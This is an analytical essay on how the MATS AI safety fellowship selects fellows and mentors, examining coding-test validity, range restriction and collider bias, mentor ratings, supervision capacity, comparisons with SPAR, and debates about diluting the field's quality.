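| Highest fifth | 337 | 97 | 29% |

The composite contains information about what mentors want, but MATS overstates how much. MATS says applicants in the top tenth have a roughly 60 to 70 per cent chance of being ranked. That can't be right, because 60 per cent of the top tenth would be 101 people, and streams ranked only 97 in the whole top fifth.

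To find out whether mentors' choices are good, MATS needs to know how people perform once they arrive.

### Coding scores and mentor ratings

MATS's best-known finding about performance concerns CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. Applicants to three successive cohorts took the same version of the test, and mentors later rated the fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test scores with whether applicants were admitted and with fellows' average rating across the four areas.

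| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor ratings | Fellows with both scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0, winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0, summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0, winter 2025–26 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

People with high coding scores were more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them any higher afterwards. MATS calls this the CodeSignal paradox.

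The first half is not very surprising, because coding scores were part of the application, so reviewers could see them and probably used them. The analysis also scored anyone caught cheating as zero, which would raise the AUC if reviewers rejected cheaters. MATS used a different CodeSignal test in summer 2026. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, also from MATS, reports that this test had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting who was ranked, among the 676 people who reached the streams and had a score.

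Weighting the three cohorts by size gives an average correlation between CodeSignal scores and performance of about −0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.06. MATS concludes that CodeSignal doesn't predict performance. Three similar results are better evidence than one, but MATS measured all three among people it had already admitted, while the test is meant for choosing among applicants.

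### How selection can hide a useful test

One way selection hides a test's value is range restriction. If a programme admits only people with high scores, the remaining differences in score are small compared with everything else that affects performance. Suppose a test has a validity of r among all applicants, and the spread of scores among those admitted is a fraction s of the spread in the pool. The correlation among those admitted is then

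r × s / √(1 − r² + r²s²).

If the programme admits the top tenth of applicants on the test alone, the standard deviation of test scores among fellows is 0.41 times that among applicants (s = 0.41). A correlation of 0.5 between test scores and later research performance among applicants then falls to 0.23 among fellows.

MATS selects people for several strengths, not coding alone, and this creates a further problem. Suppose 400 people apply to a fellowship, 100 with each combination of strong or weak coding and good or poor research judgement. Good judgement adds two points to a person's performance, and strong coding adds one. The fellowship admits everyone with at least one strength and rejects the 100 people with neither.

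| | Average performance of all applicants | Average performance of those admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong coders | 2 | 2 |
| Weak coders | 1 | 2 |

Coding ability improves performance in this example, but it doesn't predict performance among the fellows. Every weak coder who got in has good judgement, because the programme rejected weak coders without it, while only half of the strong coders do. The strong coders' advantage in coding exactly offsets their poorer average judgement.

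The fellowship would still be wrong to drop the coding test. Without it, the best way to fill the same 300 places would be to take the 200 people with good judgement and 100 of the others at random. Average performance would then fall from 2 to 1.83.

Now suppose coding adds nothing to performance. Among the people admitted, strong coders would average one point and weak coders two, so the useless test would correlate negatively with performance. Statisticians call this distortion collider bias. It arises when two separate traits both affect who enters the sample, which makes them look negatively related within it.

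*A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) illustrates this effect with basketball. Height helps, but among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, the paper found no significant correlation between height and points scored. Short players reach the league only if they are exceptional in other ways. A narrow range of heights doesn't explain the result, since the players ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches.

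They then simulated ten million university applicants with four traits that each affected whether a student would finish a degree. When the university admitted the top tenth on four measures combined, a test that measured nothing was negatively correlated with finishing. The same happened when the university rejected only one applicant in twenty. Among admitted students, the correlation between a valid test and finishing could be positive, zero or negative, depending on the details. In a simulation where it was zero, ignoring the test still lowered the share of students who finished from 62.8 to 60.8 per cent.

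Huber and colleagues go further and argue that the absence of a negative correlation is evidence that a test works. On that view, MATS has drawn nearly the opposite of the right conclusion. Their argument assumes that selectors let one strength make up for another, and that the test doesn't merely duplicate the other evidence. Both assumptions are probably true of MATS, but the argument also requires enough data to distinguish a correlation of zero from a slightly negative one, and MATS doesn't have that much.

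In a rough model of what MATS's results could mean, a programme admits one applicant in ten on a weighted mix of coding score and the rest of the application. The two parts are independent, and the rest of the application has a correlation of 0.5 with performance. The programme gives coding enough weight to produce an admission AUC of about 0.73, MATS's average over the three cohorts.

| Validity of the coding test among all applicants | Correlation among those admitted |
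| --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 |

MATS's average of −0.09 matches a validity of 0.1, and the margin of error allows for validities from zero to a little over 0.2. So CodeSignal is unlikely to be more than a weak predictor, and it may be useless. If the rest of the application predicts performance less well than the model assumes, the distortion is smaller and CodeSignal's estimated validity is lower.

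The separate ratings are weak evidence that something like this happened. MATS describes the correlations between coding scores and individual ratings as small and inconsistent, but the correlation with mission alignment was negative all three times (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Perhaps MATS admitted some weak coders because they clearly cared about AI safety, and some strong coders who cared less. Or strong coders may be less committed on average, even among applicants. Only data on the whole applicant pool could distinguish between these explanations.

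### How much does the whole application reveal?

CodeSignal is only one part of an application. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests many features together, including education, a language model's counts of each applicant's skills and, for the later two cohorts, central review scores. It reports R², the share of the variation in mentor ratings that the features explain. The square root of R² is the equivalent r.

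| Cohort | Fellows | R² | r | r after adjusting for overfitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 0.28 | 0 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 0.51 | 0.34 |

MATS summarises these results as "under 25 per cent", but its own figures are at least 25 per cent in two of the three cohorts. The sample sizes are also uncertain, because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts.

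The raw figures are too high because a model with many features and few people will fit some of the noise. MATS seems to have used five features for the first cohort and nine for each of the others. With that many features, completely random data would produce an average R² of 9, 14 and 17 per cent. The last column of the table corrects for this with the standard formula,

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1)/(n − k − 1),

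where n is the number of fellows and k the number of features. This gives about 0, 23 and 12 per cent, so MATS's summary turns out to be about right after all.

Most of what remains seems to come from the central review. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four review scores alone (research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation) explain 16 per cent of the variation in cohort 8.0 and 18 per cent in cohort 9.0. After the same correction, both figures are about 12 per cent, equivalent to an r of 0.35. MATS also had a language model sort each applicant's skills into "familiar", "applied" and "expert", as it did in summer 2026. The number of skills in each category explains 5 and 6 per cent of the variation, or about 1 per cent after correction.

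MATS warns that this comparison is unfair to the new system, which turns such evidence into more detailed scores. This is reasonable, but it also means nobody has shown that the language-model scores predict performance as well as the older review by human graders.

Range restriction, by contrast, makes the estimates too low. If the fellows were exactly the top tenth of applicants on the review scores, an r of 0.35 among fellows would correspond to 0.67 among all applicants. The right correction is probably smaller, because MATS also admitted people for other reasons, which leaves more variation in the fellows' scores. With samples this small, correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 are both plausible, and most of the earlier calculations about pool size used these values.

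MATS also suggests that it can at most identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, since ranking the strongest ones is largely guesswork. The evidence fits the claim about ranking strong applicants. MATS may also be able to identify those who are unlikely to succeed, but these data can't show that, because mentors rated only people who got in, which excludes the bottom of the pool.

References have the same problem. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that mentors gave cohort 9.0 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation an average of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for other fellows. Fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest. This second gap is larger, but academic references could still be a good sign. A reference from a machine-learning professor may have helped people with otherwise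 weaker applications get in, which would lower the group's average rating. Knowing whether a fellow had an AI safety referee did not improve predictions based on the review scores.

### A test that MATS didn't design

In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that gave some applicants a five-hour take-home exercise in research engineering. MATS did not help design the exercise, so MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* treats the results as an independent check on the composite. Among the 87 people who completed the exercise, the composite's correlation with their results was 0.05 (margin of error −0.17 to 0.26). CodeSignal's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, but its margin of error also includes zero.

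Those 87 people had already passed several filters, so both range restriction and collider bias apply. Applicants with high mathematics scores did worse than the others, perhaps because they had reached the exercise with weaker engineering skills. The exercise also tests engineering, while the composite gives half its weight to research skill, so a low correlation between them would be unsurprising even if each were a good measure of what it tests.

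The exercise is another admission test. The six people the stream made offers to averaged 31.8 on it, and the 80 it rejected afterwards averaged 22.2. This shows that the stream gave weight to the scores, but not that high scorers do better research.

### What do mentor ratings measure?

Mentor ratings are the closest thing MATS has to a direct measure of performance, but they may not distinguish the four qualities mentors score. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 62, 60, 66 and 69 per cent of the variation in ratings in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. (Its summary says 60 to 80 per cent.) If the four ratings were unrelated, the figure would be about 25 per cent. These shares imply that the ratings correlate with one another at roughly 0.5 to 0.6 on average.

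MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone colours every specific judgement about them. *Trust Me, I Know Them*, a study by Towaij, Gawad and colleagues of whether interviewers favour surgery applicants they already know, notes that researchers have described the same effect in assessments of medical trainees. But good researchers may also know more about AI safety and execute projects better, in which case the ratings would be correlated without any halo effect. Separating the two explanations would require ratings from a second person who knew the fellow's work but had formed no general impression of them.

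Mentors at MATS also choose the people they rate. A mentor who argued for a candidate may be reluctant to admit a mistake, or may be especially disappointed if the person turns out to be merely good. With about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, most mentors rate only one or two people, so it's hard to tell a generous mentor from one with excellent fellows. If strict mentors attract the best coders, this alone would lower the correlation between coding and ratings.

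Random differences in how generously raters score fellows weaken every correlation with the ratings. If only half the variation in ratings reflected real differences between fellows, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. The filters may therefore select better than the measured correlations suggest.

Other measures of performance correlate only weakly with mentor ratings. Fellows write a research plan, which reviewers score. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentor ratings in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. The scores' correlations with the number of papers each fellow later published were all within 0.04 of zero. The measures might capture different aspects of good research, or some might be mostly noise.

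Publications seem easier to predict. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for whether a fellow later published anything. However, the model was tested on the same people it was fitted to, and cohort 8.0 had only 21 of them. For the later cohorts, its strongest feature was the reviewers' score for previous publications, so the result may mainly reflect that people who have published before tend to publish again. The AUCs also don't measure the quality of the papers.

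Average ratings have changed little over four cohorts, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS takes the stable ratings as evidence that changes in selection make little difference and that the applicant pool probably sets the limit on quality, but they don't establish either point. Mentors may judge fellows against the standard they have come to expect, which would keep the average near 7 even if fellows improved a lot. The share rated 8 or higher also rose from 25 to 40 per cent when MATS introduced partial central review in cohort 9.0, and a rise that large would happen by chance only about one time in 40 or 50. But MATS calculated the overall rating slightly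 differently for that cohort, so the rise may not be real.

Ratings of the summer 2026 cohort would be the most useful, because it was the first to go through the full central scoring system. MATS completed its analyses in May, before mentors had supervised anyone in that cohort, and no ratings of the cohort seem to be public yet.

### Choosing people by watching them work

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, relies much less on CVs. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, his announcement for the winter 2025–26 cohort, he asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 of them then join a paid five-week online exploration phase. They prepare part-time for three weeks, then work full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda picks about eight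 people for the 12-week fellowship, mostly based on the sprint.

In winter 2023–24, before the current system, MATS already used a month of remote training and a research sprint to help decide which of Nanda's trainees would continue. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced an exploration phase for summer 2026, running from 2 February to 6 March, again with about 32 people competing for about eight places.

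Selecting people by a trial like this should lead to different mistakes from selecting them by CV. It also gives outsiders a chance. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had little previous experience of mechanistic interpretability, and he says they did very well.

If the sprint predicts performance much better than the paperwork, the gain could be large. Choosing the best quarter of a group on evidence with a validity of 0.35 raises average ability by 0.44 standard deviations, and a validity of 0.7 would double that. But nobody has measured the validity of Nanda's trial, and he describes his assessment of applicants as "still super noisy". Two weeks is a short time for a research project, and a good researcher may pick a question that leads nowhere. Since people work in pairs, Nanda also has to decide who deserves the credit.

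Nanda's trial seems to miss some good candidates. Of the people he didn't keep in summer 2025, five found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. His recent fellows have all published at leading machine-learning conferences, but they had 12 weeks of his supervision, so their success doesn't show how well he chose them.

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through the regular MATS process, so the summer 2026 data can be used to compare his judgement with the central score.

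| | Trainees | Average composite | Ranked by a stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the central gate | 9 | 2.87 | 5 (56%) |
| Failed the central gate | 14 | 2.12 | 8 (57%) |

It's tempting to conclude that the central gate would have thrown away eight good researchers. The comparison can't show that, because MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes most of those rankings to Nanda's separate process. He had already picked these people for the exploration phase, and by the time he ranked them he had probably watched them work for five weeks. His decision to rank them shows that he still liked them, which isn't an independent check on whether he was right. (He had only about eight places, so other streams may have ranked some of the 13, or Nanda may have ranked more people than he could take.)

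The table is weak even as a measure of disagreement, because with groups of nine and 14, the true difference in ranking rates could be 40 percentage points in either direction. Collider bias applies here too, since trainees with weak CVs had to do especially well on the research task to get into the exploration phase.

MATS nevertheless argues that the composite correctly identified the 14 as below the bar. This is circular, because the composite defines the bar. A proper test would compare how people who failed the gate and people who passed it performed in the fellowship, ideally as judged by readers who didn't know who had passed.

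The fellowship itself is the longest trial in the programme. Fellows can then apply for an extension, and MATS accepts roughly 80 per cent of those who do. By then mentors have seen 12 weeks of each person's research, far more evidence than anyone had at admission. The high acceptance rate may mean that most fellows are good enough to continue or that this final filter is lenient. Some weaker fellows may also decide not to apply.

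### Testing the people who didn't get in

Yale's student group for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, used to interview applicants for its introductory fellowship and admit only those with the highest scores. After some people who had barely got in became extremely engaged, McCurdy and Woodside compared fellows' scores with how involved they later became in the group. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that they found no correlation. The comparison covered only admitted fellows, so it could not show how involved the rejected applicants would have become.

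Readers raised the same objections that apply to CodeSignal, and one of them used the basketball example. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in some terms they had rejected only a minority of the people they interviewed, so selection could not have hidden much. But their samples were so small that for one term the 95 per cent margin of error ran from −0.75 to 0.5, which rules out almost nothing. They defended dropping the scores on the grounds that interviews took a lot of time and two years of data had given no sign that they helped.

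The group could learn very little from the applicants it had rejected. It knew of about three who later became involved in the group, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. Following up the rest would not have solved the problem. The fellowship was supposed to make people more engaged, so if fellows did better than rejected applicants, that could reflect either good selection or the effect of the programme. For the next round, the group admitted everyone it interviewed so that it could later test the scores on the full range of applicants.

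MATS can't admit everyone, but it could fill some places at random from applicants across a wide range of scores, as one of the Yale post's readers suggested. About 85 people admitted this way would give a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between score and performance. With 12 random places in each of three cohorts a year, admitting that many would take more than two years.

In summer 2026, streams ranked 27 people who had reached them through exceptions instead of the normal cutoff. If some of these people took up places, MATS could run a quicker, rougher test by comparing their mentor ratings with those of the other fellows. Equally high ratings would suggest that the cutoff excludes people who can do the work. However, the 27 don't represent rejected applicants in general, because they all had something else in their favour, such as a top coding score.

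## How far does mentor capacity limit the number admitted?

A course organiser can give the same reading list to 100 people or 10,000, but every fellow at MATS needs an experienced researcher to supervise them. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows how long their mentors spent communicating with them. The median was two hours a week and the average three, or 24 to 36 hours per fellow over 12 weeks. A BlueDot facilitator spends at most about 30 hours on a group of eight, which is less than four hours per participant.

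Mentors can save some time by meeting fellows together. For one summer 2026 stream, on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, MATS lists a weekly hour alone with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting. The meetings therefore take three hours a week with one fellow and six with four. Each additional fellow still adds an hour a week, before the mentor reads drafts or answers messages. If the mentor can't find that hour, every fellow gets less of the mentor's time. One fellow in winter 2023–24 reported that their mentor met them for only 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end and gave almost no help with the project over chat.

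Most of the extra time would come out of mentors' own research. In the same winter, 95 per cent of mentors said that taking another fellow would slow down their own projects, and 20 per cent said it would leave less time for their other fellows. MATS wrote that it would therefore rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. That makes sense for mentors, who would lose hours to a weak fellow but none to a rejected applicant, but the field may lose a good researcher. Mentors also get help with their projects and practice at managing people, so counting only the hours they spend on supervision overstates the burden.

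Recruiting more applicants doesn't give mentors more time. MATS had 756 more completed applications in summer 2026 than a year earlier, but only about 20 more places. If both summers had had 120 places, the extra applications would have lowered the acceptance rate from 8.3 to 5.4 per cent.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that fellowship applications grow 1.8-fold each year. He puts the annual growth of "deployed research talent", presumably the number of people who go on to do research, at only 1.25-fold. If places grew at that slower rate, the acceptance rate would halve roughly every two years.

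### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS had seven mentors for 31 fellows in its first full-scale cohort, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. It accepted every prospective mentor that summer. For winter 2025–26 it accepted 27 per cent, as Kidd reported in a discussion of his post.

MATS's executives used to choose mentors themselves, partly by asking experts they trusted. For winter 2024–25 they set up a panel of advisers from research nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy institutes and grantmakers. They listed about 100 candidates, invited about 30, and appointed the 12 who were available. Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors, and four advisers typically reviewed each application. MATS accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, along with some between 5 and 7 who added variety to the research.

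The advisers also recommended how many fellows each mentor should have. For returning mentors, MATS considered ratings from previous fellows and its own staff. The mentors then chose their fellows, and the fellows often chose their specific projects.

MATS calls this a chain of trust. Staff don't have to be experts in every kind of safety research, but early mistakes carry through to later decisions. If advisers overrate a mentor, MATS gives that mentor places, and the mentor then decides who fills them. The advisers also influence which research gets done. MATS accepted a smaller share of the interpretability researchers who applied than of those working on evaluations and on controlling AI systems.

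MATS kept the advisers anonymous so that they would be frank. One reader objected that statistics about where the advisers worked gave outsiders little basis for trusting their choices. MATS later published some of the names.

### Is there a shortage of willing mentors?

At MATS, more researchers want to mentor than the programme can support. The 87 people who applied to mentor for winter 2024–25 wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to admit 80. At an average of 2.6 fellows each, about 31 mentors could have supervised the whole cohort.

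The supply of mentors has probably grown since. According to Kidd's post, mentor applications are growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from fellows. However, an earlier version gave 1.5-fold for mentors and said fellow applications were growing faster, so it's uncertain which are growing more quickly.

The 27 per cent acceptance rate is weak evidence about the quality of the people who volunteered to mentor, because MATS chose its cut-offs of 5 and 7 partly to arrive at the number of fellows it wanted. If it had been able to pay for 160 fellows instead of 80, it could have accepted more of the same 87 people. A low acceptance rate for fellows is weak evidence about their quality for much the same reason.

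Money was clearly a limit in winter 2023–24. MATS gave most mentors fewer fellows than they had asked for, and it funded places for about 18 of the cohort's 63 fellows by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. In late 2024, MATS said it would like to add more interested mentors and fellows at $35,000 per fellow, and that earlier donations had paid for about 11 fellows. Kidd later put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

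Those figures probably leave out the value of mentors' time, which is hard to price. MATS asked mentors what its staff support was worth to them and how many hours it saved, and their answers implied a value of about $690 per hour of their time. At that rate, 24 to 36 hours of supervision would be worth about $17,000 to $25,000, adding roughly 40 to 60 per cent to the cost of a fellow.

With more money, MATS could perhaps have grown by half in summer 2026 by admitting the 63 people on its waiting list, whom mentors had already judged good enough to rank. This would have cost about $2.6 million and taken another 126 to 189 hours of mentors' time a week. The room for growth may have been smaller, because mentors probably ranked some people as replacements in case their first choices declined.

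The number of fellows per mentor has also fallen.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 to 23 | about 3 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Mentor numbers grew 14-fold while the number of fellows grew fourfold. There is now just over one fellow per mentor, but this ratio understates a typical mentor's load because many mentors share the work. In the largest group, which MATS calls the "megastream", researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere use a joint application, and a project can have several co-mentors. In winter 2024–25, the median fellow shared a mentor with two other fellows, counting co-mentors as one. Still, the ratio probably would not have fallen so far if a shortage of willing mentors were MATS's main constraint.

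Popular streams can remain short of mentors even when there are plenty overall, because an extra mentor in biosecurity doesn't help someone who wants to study the internals of language models. In winter 2023–24, individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent.

MATS staff have argued that an extra place often lets them support a mentor with different requirements, so the additional fellow isn't simply the next-ranked applicant. A critic replied that the last people admitted would still usually be weaker than the median fellow, since MATS would drop the weaker ones first if it had fewer places. Both can be right, because an additional mentor may find someone excellent whom no other mentor wanted, but advisers probably rated that mentor lower than the ones MATS had already accepted.

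### Supervising a fellow or managing an employee

John Teichman of MATS found a more serious shortage when he interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They told him that safety organisations lack senior people who can supervise junior staff, even when there is money to hire. Each senior researcher can support only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations therefore prefer people who need little supervision.

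This doesn't contradict the surplus of volunteers at MATS. Someone who can spare three hours a week for 12 weeks, while MATS handles the housing, funding and administration, may have no room to manage an employee permanently. Fellowships can therefore grow faster than the jobs their graduates hope to get. If MATS doubled in size and employers' capacity to supervise stayed the same, many of the additional graduates would compete for the same posts. (Some large organisations had senior staff with time to supervise more people, but internal limits on headcount kept them from hiring.)

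AI tools could make the shortage worse for juniors. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and found that senior engineers used coding agents much better than junior engineers, who often accept bad code. Mentors may also become less interested in fellows who mainly run experiments, because an AI agent could do some of that work without taking up mentoring time.

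MATS is expanding anyway. With the ten-week autumn cohort, a mentor who takes part in every cohort now supervises fellows for about 34 weeks a year instead of 24. MATS will need more time from its current mentors or have to recruit others. Kidd also announced plans for a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, which might eventually supply some of the new mentors.

### How much time do research managers save?

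MATS employs research managers to make mentors' time go further. They meet fellows regularly to discuss their progress and help them get past obstacles. When MATS tried this with the mentor Ethan Perez in autumn 2023, a staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of his fellows and sent him a written report. Perez said these reports gave him almost all the value he got from his own individual check-ins.

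MATS then offered research managers more widely in winter 2023–24 and asked mentors what difference the managers had made. The median mentor reported accomplishing 10 per cent more and gaining four productive hours over the ten-week programme, or 24 minutes a week. An extra fellow takes a mentor two or three hours a week, at least five times as much. If 100 mentors each saved 24 minutes a week and MATS could somehow pool the time, it would be enough to supervise 13 to 20 more fellows.

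The two estimates seem inconsistent, because 10 per cent of a full-time job over ten weeks would be about 40 hours. They are closer if mentors were thinking only of their work for MATS, since someone who spent four hours a week on it would save four hours in total. The evidence is also thin, because the totals MATS reported imply that only about 15 mentors answered, and they could only estimate how much they would have done without a research manager. The average gain, 8.9 hours, was higher than the median, so a few mentors apparently benefited much more than the rest.

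Research managers may improve the fellowship more than they reduce mentors' workload. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have given their fellows the same support without a research manager, 57 per cent said probably not. In those cases the fellows got extra help, but the mentor may have saved little time. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on fellows' feedback, which probably made supervision take longer. Two-fifths of the mentors who had research managers said the managers would benefit from more research experience, which limits how much technical supervision they can take over.

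According to MATS, research managers met most fellows and mentors every week by summer 2026. There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate of how much time research managers save. The programme has roughly doubled in size since the survey and has many more mentors, so the old figures may no longer apply.

### Adding places with less senior supervision

Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four or five times as many candidates. But cutting a 12-week fellowship to four weeks would only triple the number of participants each year. To reach four or five times as many, mentors would have to supervise more people at once or give each person less attention. The trials would also produce less research.

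Other interviewees wanted longer assessments, because three months is often too short to tell who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision. A short trial might therefore help an employer find someone suited to a particular job, but it would be a poor replacement for a fellowship meant to train people.

Some forms of teaching scale well. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda's trainees attended his lectures and watched him do research live, which took no more of his time with 30 people than with ten. Fifteen people took part without a stipend because MATS couldn't afford to pay them. But Nanda still had to judge individual projects to decide whom to keep, and advice on a particular project is much harder to give to a large group.

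Fellowships can also recruit less experienced supervisors. SPAR typically looks for mentors with as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so people can become mentors soon after finishing a fellowship. MATS had 446 alumni by the time of Kidd's fundraising appeal. If one in ten mentored two people each, that would create about 90 places. In one of MATS's autumn 2026 biosecurity streams, the lead mentor offers a weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes, and a postdoc or PhD student in the same group gives additional feedback about once a week.

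The main risk is that new mentors will lack research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. Teichman's interviewees considered it perhaps the most essential skill for fellows to learn and the hardest to teach. Someone who has just finished a first project may be able to explain the methods well but have little idea which projects are worth doing.

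SPAR has grown quickly with this approach. It offered over 80 projects in autumn 2025, nearly double the previous round, and over 130 in spring 2026. It accepted about 300 people in the autumn round, roughly three times as many as a MATS cohort at the time. Kidd attributes the difference to SPAR being remote, accepting people part-time and paying no stipends. SPAR's cost per person is therefore probably far below the $40,800 for an additional MATS fellow. Kairos, which runs SPAR, has also raised $50 million for its programmes, so money is unlikely to be limiting SPAR at present.

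Even so, SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small. SPAR sets no strict maximum team size, but it has advised mentors against taking more people than they can properly supervise.

Kidd would bet that SPAR participants have a significantly lower average research impact than MATS fellows, though he warned that other differences between the programmes could confound a comparison. He suggested following participants from several programmes over time to find out. His expectation is so far untested, and he has an interest in MATS doing well.

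We should expect the average SPAR participant to achieve less than the average MATS fellow, even if an hour of their work is just as valuable, because they work fewer hours. At 12.5 hours a week, the middle of SPAR's range, 300 participants would do about 49,000 hours of work in total, almost the same as 100 MATS fellows working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. A lower average per participant therefore wouldn't show that SPAR makes worse use of people's time.

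If mentors' time is the scarce resource, impact per hour of supervision is a more useful comparison. SPAR mentors commit between two and ten hours a week. If each of the 80 autumn projects took six hours a week of one mentor's time, each participant would account for 1.6 hours a week, compared with two or three at MATS. SPAR's average impact per person would then need to be between about half and four-fifths of MATS's to match its impact per hour of supervision. The threshold would be lower if SPAR's mentors would otherwise spend their time on less valuable work, which seems likely because SPAR also invites graduate students to apply as mentors.

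## Does strict selection prevent a fall in the field's quality?

Kidd expects SPAR participants to have less impact on average than MATS fellows. Some critics of rapid growth would call that quality dilution, but others mean something different by the term. They have at least four separate worries:

- Programmes will admit weaker people.
- Applicants will learn to imitate whatever selectors measure.
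- Selectors will favour one kind of work and neglect others that the field needs.
- Outreach will change the motives and culture of everyone it reaches, including people whom no programme admits.

A strict final stage directly prevents only the admission of weak applicants. It gives applicants more reason to imitate the qualities selectors measure, because fewer of them get in. It can't correct a preference for one kind of work if the selectors share it, and it comes too late to undo the effects of outreach.

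Kidd writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he doesn't really understand the worry about dilution. He argues that if outreach brings in many weak people, grantmakers and programmes such as ARENA and MATS can keep their standards high, forums can moderate more strictly, and funders can slow the field's growth as a last resort. He also doubts that growth would lower the average, since most smart people don't work on AI safety yet. Even if it did, he would expect the field's total impact to increase. Kidd acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest because he runs one of the programmes that would grow.

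### What MATS told its critics in 2023

MATS was more sympathetic in 2023, when it replied to fears of "mass movement building". It called the concerns real and important and listed what it was doing about each. On the shortage of jobs, it pointed out that alumni had already started three teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, that hired others. It also counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more safety-relevant work or gained skills for a later safety job.

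Critics also complained that such programmes train people who then make AI more capable. MATS answered that its typical fellow was already a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and would probably have worked in machine learning anyway. It advertised mainly within the AI safety community, paid much less than an industry internship, and asked demanding questions about AI safety on its application form.

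The remaining complaint was that newcomers defer too much to their mentors. MATS required each fellow to write a plan explaining which threat their research addressed and how it would help. It mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups, and several fellows switched mentors when their interests changed. These measures could help fellows, but not people who take an introductory course and never apply to MATS.

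MATS also guessed that adding one typical fellow to safety work offsets adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because safety has more easy problems left and most capabilities work achieves little. By that estimate, five capabilities researchers would cancel out at most one safety researcher, and MATS thought a cohort very unlikely to produce as many as five. But it gave no evidence for the ratio, and someone able enough to get into MATS may not be a typical capabilities researcher.

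Kidd later estimated that about 2 per cent of alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies, which would be nine people out of 446. If each did ten times as much harm as a typical capabilities researcher, they would cancel out nine to 18 safety researchers. About 80 per cent of alumni, or 357 people, work on AI safety. MATS would therefore do more good than harm unless nearly all of those 357 would have worked on safety without it. This assumes that their safety work is useful, which some of Kidd's critics doubt in the case of the 22 per cent of alumni who do safety work at for-profit companies.

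Some of the safeguards from 2023 seem to have weakened. That year, MATS required knowledge equivalent to an introductory course. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen recalls having to take such a course online before the fourth MATS cohort but not before the eighth, in summer 2025. By summer 2023, MATS had also begun to advertise more widely, on Twitter and through AI safety communicator Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. It expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat.

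### Have MATS fellows become better or worse?

In the discussion of his post, Kidd said that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, was astonished, because he thought it obvious that the median fellow had become worse over the last few cohorts. He also claimed that, at the end of the programme, half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. He accepted that recent fellows might be better at machine learning, but thought they would contribute less to the field.

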